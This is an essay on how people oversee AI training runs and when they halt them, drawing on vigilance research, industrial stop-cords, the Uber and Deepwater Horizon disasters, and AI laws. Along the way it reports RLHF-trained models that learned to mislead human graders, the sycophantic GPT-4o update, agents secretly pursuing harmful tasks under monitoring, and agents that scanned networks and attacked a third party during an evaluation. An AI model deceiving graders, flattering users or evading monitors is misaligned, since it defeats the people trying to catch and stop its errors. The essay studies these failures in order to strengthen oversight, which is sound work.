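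In training runs, the first of these errors is particularly hard to detect. If a monitor clears a transcript and the reviewer agrees without really reading it, the records will show that two independent checks found nothing.

### The car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat behind a working steering wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

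The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down at the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. At its initial speed of 45 mph, the car would travel roughly 110 meters in 5.6 seconds and 20 meters in one second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact.

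Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to do so. It had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash and found that it could have been avoided in 17, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

The override itself worked. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that another operator had taken control on an earlier drive to avoid a head-on collision.

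The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to putting the operator's failure first. The car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, and he considers the loss of vigilance inevitable.

His objection has some merit. The trip had lasted only 19 minutes and the operator was distracted by her phone throughout, so fatigue from a long watch is a poor explanation. But Uber could have predicted that some operator would eventually stop watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and it had removed the systems that might have compensated for the lapse. A developer that relies on one person watching a screen during a training run would be taking the same risk.

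### When training makes errors harder to see

Unlike the pointer on Mackworth's clock, a language model can adapt to the people watching it, because RL rewards whatever gets a high score, including mistakes that a grader overlooks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In RLHF (RL from human feedback), the reward comes from people's judgments or an imitation of them.

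The experiment used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which was which.

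People approved the outputs more often after RL, although the models had barely improved. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved and the share of all their verdicts that were wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RL | After RL | Mistaken verdicts, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
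| Questions, judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the second row, the readers did worse than chance after RL, even though they used their full three minutes both before and after. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RL and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that students usually looked for first. Some of its faulty programs passed every test a student wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

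The question-answering readers probably had too little time to represent careful review. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take nearly 16 minutes to read. The programming reward also makes the result less surprising. Wen and colleagues noticed in a pilot study that students relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest ones. This imitated the students reasonably well, but it also rewarded programs that passed only easy tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often.

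Both models had only about 7 billion parameters and the experiment is now two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would miss a frontier model's errors in 2026. The mechanism is still relevant wherever a grader checks only part of what the developer cares about. It also weakens the common safeguard of spot-checking a few outputs, because the developer may be fooled by the same things as the grader.

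### What an ordinary reader can still catch

Some failures are so blatant that people notice them despite these difficulties. Any reader will notice an obscene reply to an innocent question or an answer that turns into gibberish. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was this kind of failure.

A wrong answer in clear prose is harder to notice, because the reader has to work out the right answer. An expert may take longer to find a subtle programming error than the model took to write the code, and the students in Wen and colleagues' study missed many such errors when given ten minutes.

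Reviewers mostly need context to notice a failure by an agent. A note asking for a missing file looks like ordinary teamwork unless the reviewer knows that the agents are supposed to work alone. OpenAI's responders had much of this context in June 2026 and still let the evaluation continue. A contract labeler who saw a single message, without the task's rules or the network logs, would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

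### Do the usual remedies work?

Good evidence supports dividing long watches into short shifts. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and the slowing of reactions. Such breaks take up at most a tenth of the working time. However, a rested reviewer may still stop searching too soon because problems are rare.

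Planting known bad examples among the real ones makes failures less rare for reviewers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and others to improve the detection of rare targets. They tried slowing people down, using two searchers and mixing in more common targets, among other things. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms, as one would expect if people had simply lowered their threshold for reporting a target. More false alarms may be acceptable when halting a run by mistake does little harm.

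*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people trained with frequent signals do better even after the signals become rare. New reviewers could therefore start by reviewing a set of old incidents. Results from medicine are less encouraging, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

Planted examples also measure a reviewer's recall, which is otherwise nearly impossible to know. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted examples, their recall is about 70%, give or take 12 percentage points. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of problem someone thought to plant, and it can mislead about others. For example, Wen and colleagues found that a probe that had caught a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than guessing on their own model, whose misleading behavior had emerged from ordinary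 training.

Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planting old transcripts in a review queue avoids this problem if reviewers know about the practice and learn afterward which transcripts were tests. Reviewers must never assume that an alarming transcript is probably a test.

A second reader helps less when both readers tend to miss the same problems. If each misses 30% of problems independently, both miss only 9%. But if a fifth of the problems are invisible to everyone and each reader catches 87.5% of the rest, each still misses 30%, and both miss about 21%. A second reader with different expertise, such as a security engineer reading after a mathematician, would probably help more than a second mathematician. The readers should also give their verdicts separately, because each may relax if they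 know the other is looking.

AI-written critiques are the most promising way to help people find errors that take expertise to spot. In 2022, William Saunders and others at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and helped mainly by rejecting some of its false alarms.

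Having software screen cases before people review them also seems to work for monitoring agents. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used transcripts in which some agents were secretly pursuing a harmful task. Human review worked best when people saw only the cases that software had flagged, which raised the detection rate by about 15% with the false alarm rate held at 1%.

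AI assistance can fail in the way Parasuraman and Manzey describe if a reader sees no criticism from it and concludes there is nothing to criticize. Wen and colleagues note that few tests of such assistance have used errors that are actually misleading. Checking the assistant also takes time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's advice as well. A simple precaution is to have people record a first verdict on some transcripts before they see the software's assessment.

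### The cost to the people who read

Some of the material reviewers are supposed to catch is unpleasant to read, and some people read it full time. In 2021, workers in Kenya employed by the contractor Sama labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in 2023 that they earned less than $2 an hour and that some read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama said the number was 70. All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the contract eight months early.

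Social media companies have had the same trouble on a larger scale. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

The effect on accuracy is harder to establish. Bainbridge refers to many studies from industry in which high stress led to errors, and poor health and low job satisfaction led to absenteeism. Reading about torture probably has similar effects, but that is an inference from other kinds of work. Turnover probably also makes review less accurate, because a reviewer who has read a model's outputs for months knows what is normal for it, and a replacement has to learn this from scratch.

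The most disturbing text is often the easiest for software to recognize, so developers could have reviewers spend most of their time on failures that look normal.

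## What makes people use a stop, or hold back?

The comparison behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives a threshold for any halt, which is worth ordering when

p > C/L,

where p is the chance that the trouble is real, C is the cost of the halt, and L is the loss it would still prevent. An on-call engineer, a company and the public each face different costs and losses, which explains a good deal about why people leave a stop unused.

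### The price of an hour

Suppose again that idle processors cost $20,000 an hour. A two-month run would then cost about $29 million. This is consistent with Anthropic's prospectus, which says frontier training can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Suppose also that agents in the run may be about to do $10 million of damage to another company.

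| Response | Cost | Worth it if the chance of real trouble exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for an hour | $20,000 | 0.2% |
| Roll back three days of training | $1.44 million | 14% |
| Halt for two weeks | $6.72 million | 67% |

Staff who see a 1% chance of trouble should therefore halt for an hour but not roll anything back yet. They can use the hour to investigate, and if the chance turns out to be 20%, a rollback is justified too.

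The stop in the first row costs little because engineers can resume the run from a checkpoint. If they could not, stopping halfway would throw away about $14 million of work, which even a certain loss of $10 million would not justify.

### After fifty false alarms

Suppose that one alert in 100 is real and that staff halt the run for an hour for each one. On average, a hundred halts cost $2 million and prevent one loss of $10 million, so the policy saves five times what it costs. It won't feel worthwhile to the person on call, because there is a 61% chance that the first 50 alerts will all be false.

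Suppose that before those 50 false alarms, the person thought it equally likely that 1% of the alerts are real and that none are. They should now give the first possibility a 38% chance, which makes the next alert 0.38% likely to be real. That is still above the 0.2% threshold. Ignoring an alert would make sense only after about 138 false alarms in a row.

People tend to respond less often to alarms that are often false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the volunteers responded roughly as often as the alarms were real. If on-call staff did the same with alerts that were real 1% of the time, they would halt the run for only one real problem in 100. That is a crude extrapolation from a laboratory, but hospitals have had similar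 trouble with real patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and a common factor was that staff had become used to constant alarms.

If software ordered the short halts, it would save time and spare the on-call engineer from feeling foolish about stopping a run for the fiftieth time.

### What a mistake costs the person who makes it

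An engineer who halts a run by mistake has to explain it to colleagues, while one who lets a bad run continue may never hear about it or may share the blame with several others. If the engineer considers being blamed for a disaster 20 times as bad as the embarrassment of a mistaken halt, it is rational for them to halt only when the chance of disaster is above 5%. That threshold is 25 times the one that would be best for the company in the example.

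People may hold back from using a stop when workers and managers mistrust each other. In 2007, the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled a cord that can stop the assembly line about 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs about twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Fewer mistakes by Ford's workers could not alone explain a thousandfold difference, though the plants may have counted pulls differently.

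Former workers at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, which the company closed in 1982, told the radio program *This American Life* in 2010 that the line practically never stopped and that stopping it could get a worker fired. Cars came off the line with parts missing or installed wrongly, and other workers repaired them afterward. In 1984, Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant together, rehired most of the same people and told them to pull the cord whenever they had a problem. The plant's cars soon had about as few defects as those from Toyota's factories in Japan.

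This is good evidence that the workers hadn't been the problem, but weaker evidence that the cord itself helped, because Toyota also brought new managers, small teams, training in Japan and greater job security. A cord also can't help with a fault that nobody on the line can see. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick, and the workers had assembled those parts as designed.

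### When nurses could stop a doctor

In 1998, the surgical intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital began a campaign against infections from catheters placed in large veins. Doctors were supposed to follow a few steps, such as washing their hands and covering the patient with a sterile drape. Nurses later used a checklist to monitor the procedure, and the hospital authorized them to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

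Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004) report in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* that nurses had to intervene in 12 of 38 procedures in the first month of the checklist. The infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 days of catheter use in early 1998 to zero at the end of 2002. The nurses clearly used their authority to stop a procedure, but the unit made several other changes at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from that authority.

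The nurses' decision was easier because the checklist defined exactly what counted as a violation and the stop took only about a minute. An engineer who sees an internet connection from a run that should have none is in much the same position, but the decision is harder for one who thinks the model's reasoning has become slightly evasive.

Encouragement on its own seems to do little. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned anesthesiologists to take a workshop on challenging colleagues either before or after a simulated operation in which others made poor decisions. Those who took the workshop first did no better. The obstacles participants described included uncertainty about whether there was a problem and respect for the other person's experience. A second opinion made speaking up easier, which is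 a reason to have two people on call.

Stop-work authority is common in the energy industry, where companies often print it on a card that every worker carries. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues titled their 2018 study of the practice *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. As the title suggests, the card gives workers permission to stop but does not extend their deadlines.

### The authority nobody used on the Deepwater Horizon

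On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well and Transocean owned the rig. Both companies had given every worker on board the authority and the duty to stop unsafe work. In a September 2011 report, federal investigators criticized the crew for not using that authority despite several warnings.

The most important warning came from a test of whether the well was sealed. The crew reduced the pressure on the well from above and checked whether pressure built up from below. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of President Obama's national commission, the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. The crew bled off the pressure, but it returned. A second pipe showed no pressure. Someone offered an explanation for the high reading, and the crew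 and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the test as a success. The commission's experts later rejected that explanation.

The people on the Deepwater Horizon rig had a strong incentive to avoid delay. The well was about six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, and each further day cost roughly $1 million. BP eventually put its costs from the disaster at about $65 billion, so spending a day repeating the test would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that loss by one in 65,000. Nobody on the rig could have known how large the loss would be, but even if they had expected a tenth of it, a reduction of one in 6,500 would have been enough.

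The commission found that neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running the test or interpreting the result. Anyone who wanted to stop would have had to argue with more experienced people about what a pressure reading meant. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

The crew eventually shut down the pumps at about 9:30 p.m. to investigate a pressure difference, but they didn't close the well until about ten minutes later, when drilling mud was already coming up onto the rig. They had paused their own work while the dangerous process continued beneath them. OpenAI's responders similarly left the evaluation running in June 2026 while they investigated suspicious scanning.

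### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

People may also hold back because their unease seems weak next to good metrics. OpenAI had such a case in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update passed its pre-release checks. Before each release, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step they informally called "vibe checks." Some of them said this model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, although none measured sycophancy. A/B test results suggested that the small number of users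 who tried the new model liked it.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update based on a feeling. It released the model on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The A/B results were weaker evidence than they appeared. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in RL, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings among its measures, so it partly tested whether the model had learned to please users. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

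An example with invented numbers shows how this should have affected the decision. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%.

If users enjoy the fault, a faulty model is at least as likely as a sound one to get a good A/B result, so a good result is no reason to lower the 36%. Delaying the update would probably have done little harm, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to the model in about a year.

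OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had complained about nearly every one of those, ignoring them would have been more reasonable.

The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release too, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. This makes it easier for a tester to object, because a feeling that something is wrong is now an accepted reason for delay.

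This case concerned a release, not a halt to training. The testers were trying a finished candidate, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone reading samples while RL was making the model more flattering. The case is still relevant to training because a reviewer who sees a strange transcript while the reward curve is rising faces the same choice.

### Pausing while rivals keep going

A company that halts training must also consider its competitors. Suppose an 11-day pause costs about $5 million in idle processor time and would prevent a possible loss of $1 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that loss exceeds 0.5%. If the company would also lose $95 million of business to a rival that kept training, the threshold rises to 10%. If the rival pauses too, customers have no better alternative to switch to, and the threshold falls back to 0.5%.

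OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it doesn't quantify, and that OpenAI often doesn't know whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI wants common limits, and it has begun to publish the perplexity of its models as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model with a loss of 0.7 has a perplexity of about 2. A perplexity limit would suit training unusually well, because engineers already watch the loss during pretraining and would know when a run was approaching the limit. However, developers would have to measure perplexity on the same text for the numbers to be comparable.

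At about the same time, Anthropic announced its six-week delay of pretraining, from November to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety work was still unsatisfactory in January. He considered six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

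Anthropic presented the matter differently to investors. In its filing for a stock market listing in October, it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model's parameters from theft. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The headline calls the delay a training pause, though the run had not started.

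thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own and expects the rest of the industry to join in. The delay shows that it will sometimes give up several weeks alone. Whether it would give up several months is a different question, and the filing offers little reason to expect it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this doesn't prove that investors regard a delay as harmless. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, funds that track a major stock index had to buy the shares that day. The commentary's more serious objection is that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. This is a problem for rivals as well as the public, since a company willing to pause if its competitors do needs a way to know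 that they have.

Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees about the incentives but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he wrote that essay, and doubts that the industry should police itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects stopping AI development, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He wants companies to slow down, and wants a law that would apply to all of them.

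OpenAI has asked for rules too. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He would apply them only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Both companies have an interest in rules that bind their rivals, so the details deserve careful reading, but by the arithmetic above, a company that sincerely wanted to pause would want such rules too.

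### What the law says about training

The best-known legal requirement for a stop button is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias. But Article 14 covers systems in use, and Article 2 largely exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market.

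The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from development. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter checks at set points, which they can define by the amount of computing used in training. They also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This comes close to a duty to stop, but the developer judges the risks, and the code doesn't specify how fast a run must halt.

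California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. One such incident, which could easily occur during training, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law doesn't require the developer to halt the run when this happens.

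OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the European code, shows how one developer interprets these duties. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases where the risk is that a model will evade oversight, models deployed internally. OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, and may approve it for continued development if the risk is acceptable. The framework says that risk assessment "may take place" during development, so it commits OpenAI to very little while a training run is under way.

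New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Even the original prohibition applied to deployment, so it would not have required anyone to stop a training run.

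California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training itself and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security.

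| Law | What it requires during training | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly | A stop for high-risk systems in use |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Checks at set points; continue only if risks are acceptable | No specific mechanism |
| SB 53 | Public framework; reports on internal use and certain incidents | None |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | None |
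| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A written safety plan before training starts | Prompt shutdown of training and all controlled copies |

### Who is protected?

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An on-call member of a safety team should qualify for protection, but a contract labeler at a data vendor almost certainly doesn't. SB 1047 would have covered contractors who worked on such risks. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower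 law. The European code requires signatories not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

These rules protect people who disclose a danger, but they don't clearly protect someone who halts a run and turns out to be wrong, which an on-call engineer is more likely to worry about. Norwegian workplace law has a better model. An elected safety representative who believes workers are in immediate danger may halt the work until the labor inspectorate decides whether it can continue, and the representative isn't liable for the employer's losses. A similar rule for training runs would bring the engineer's own threshold for halting a run much closer to the right one.

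### Should developers have a legal duty to be able to halt training?

The argument for a duty starts from who bears the loss when something goes wrong. In the example of the 11-day pause, a company that expected to pay for the whole loss would pause if the chance of that loss exceeded 10%. If its victims bore three quarters of the loss, the threshold would rise to 40%. Hugging Face suffered the attack even though it never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation.

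A regulator could also enforce a duty to have a working stop with fairly little work. Officials could order a test halt at a random hour and time it, without having to decide what counts as misbehavior. OpenAI might have learned from such a drill before July 2026 that it could need days to find every copy of a model. It has since built Control Room voluntarily, so a company of its size can evidently manage the engineering.

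A developer loses almost no time by having a stop that works, so the usual objection about falling behind China has little force against a duty only to have one. The objection does apply to a duty to use it.

A better objection is that people often already had the ability to stop, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon did, and OpenAI's staff in June. A law that required only that ability might reassure people without changing what happens. Legislators could go further and require a halt under stated conditions. SB 1047 would have required developers to state such conditions, but a developer that writes its own can set them so high that no run ever meets them.

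Companies may also comply with the law only on paper. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He supports required risk reports but doesn't see how to stop a company from gaming them. A timed drill is harder to game than a report, though a developer could still keep some jobs out of the system the inspector tests.

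Reporting rules can also make people less willing to halt a run. If every halt triggered a report to the government, each one would bring lawyers, paperwork and perhaps a news story. Managers might then discourage short halts, which are the least disruptive and most useful kind. A safer rule would require reports of serious incidents, whether or not anyone halted the run, and exempt precautionary halts.

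Amodei's proposed law would go well beyond requiring companies to have a stop. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before they began training a new frontier model, and regulators could block the training if they found the risks unacceptable. This would give the decision to someone who doesn't lose money when a run stops, which corrects for competitive pressure. It may overcorrect, since an official who is blamed for a disaster but not for a delay has the opposite incentive to the engineer's and will tend to stop too much. That may be acceptable for a decision made once, before a run of several months. A regulator is unlikely to be much help with an overnight alert that someone has to settle in half an hour.
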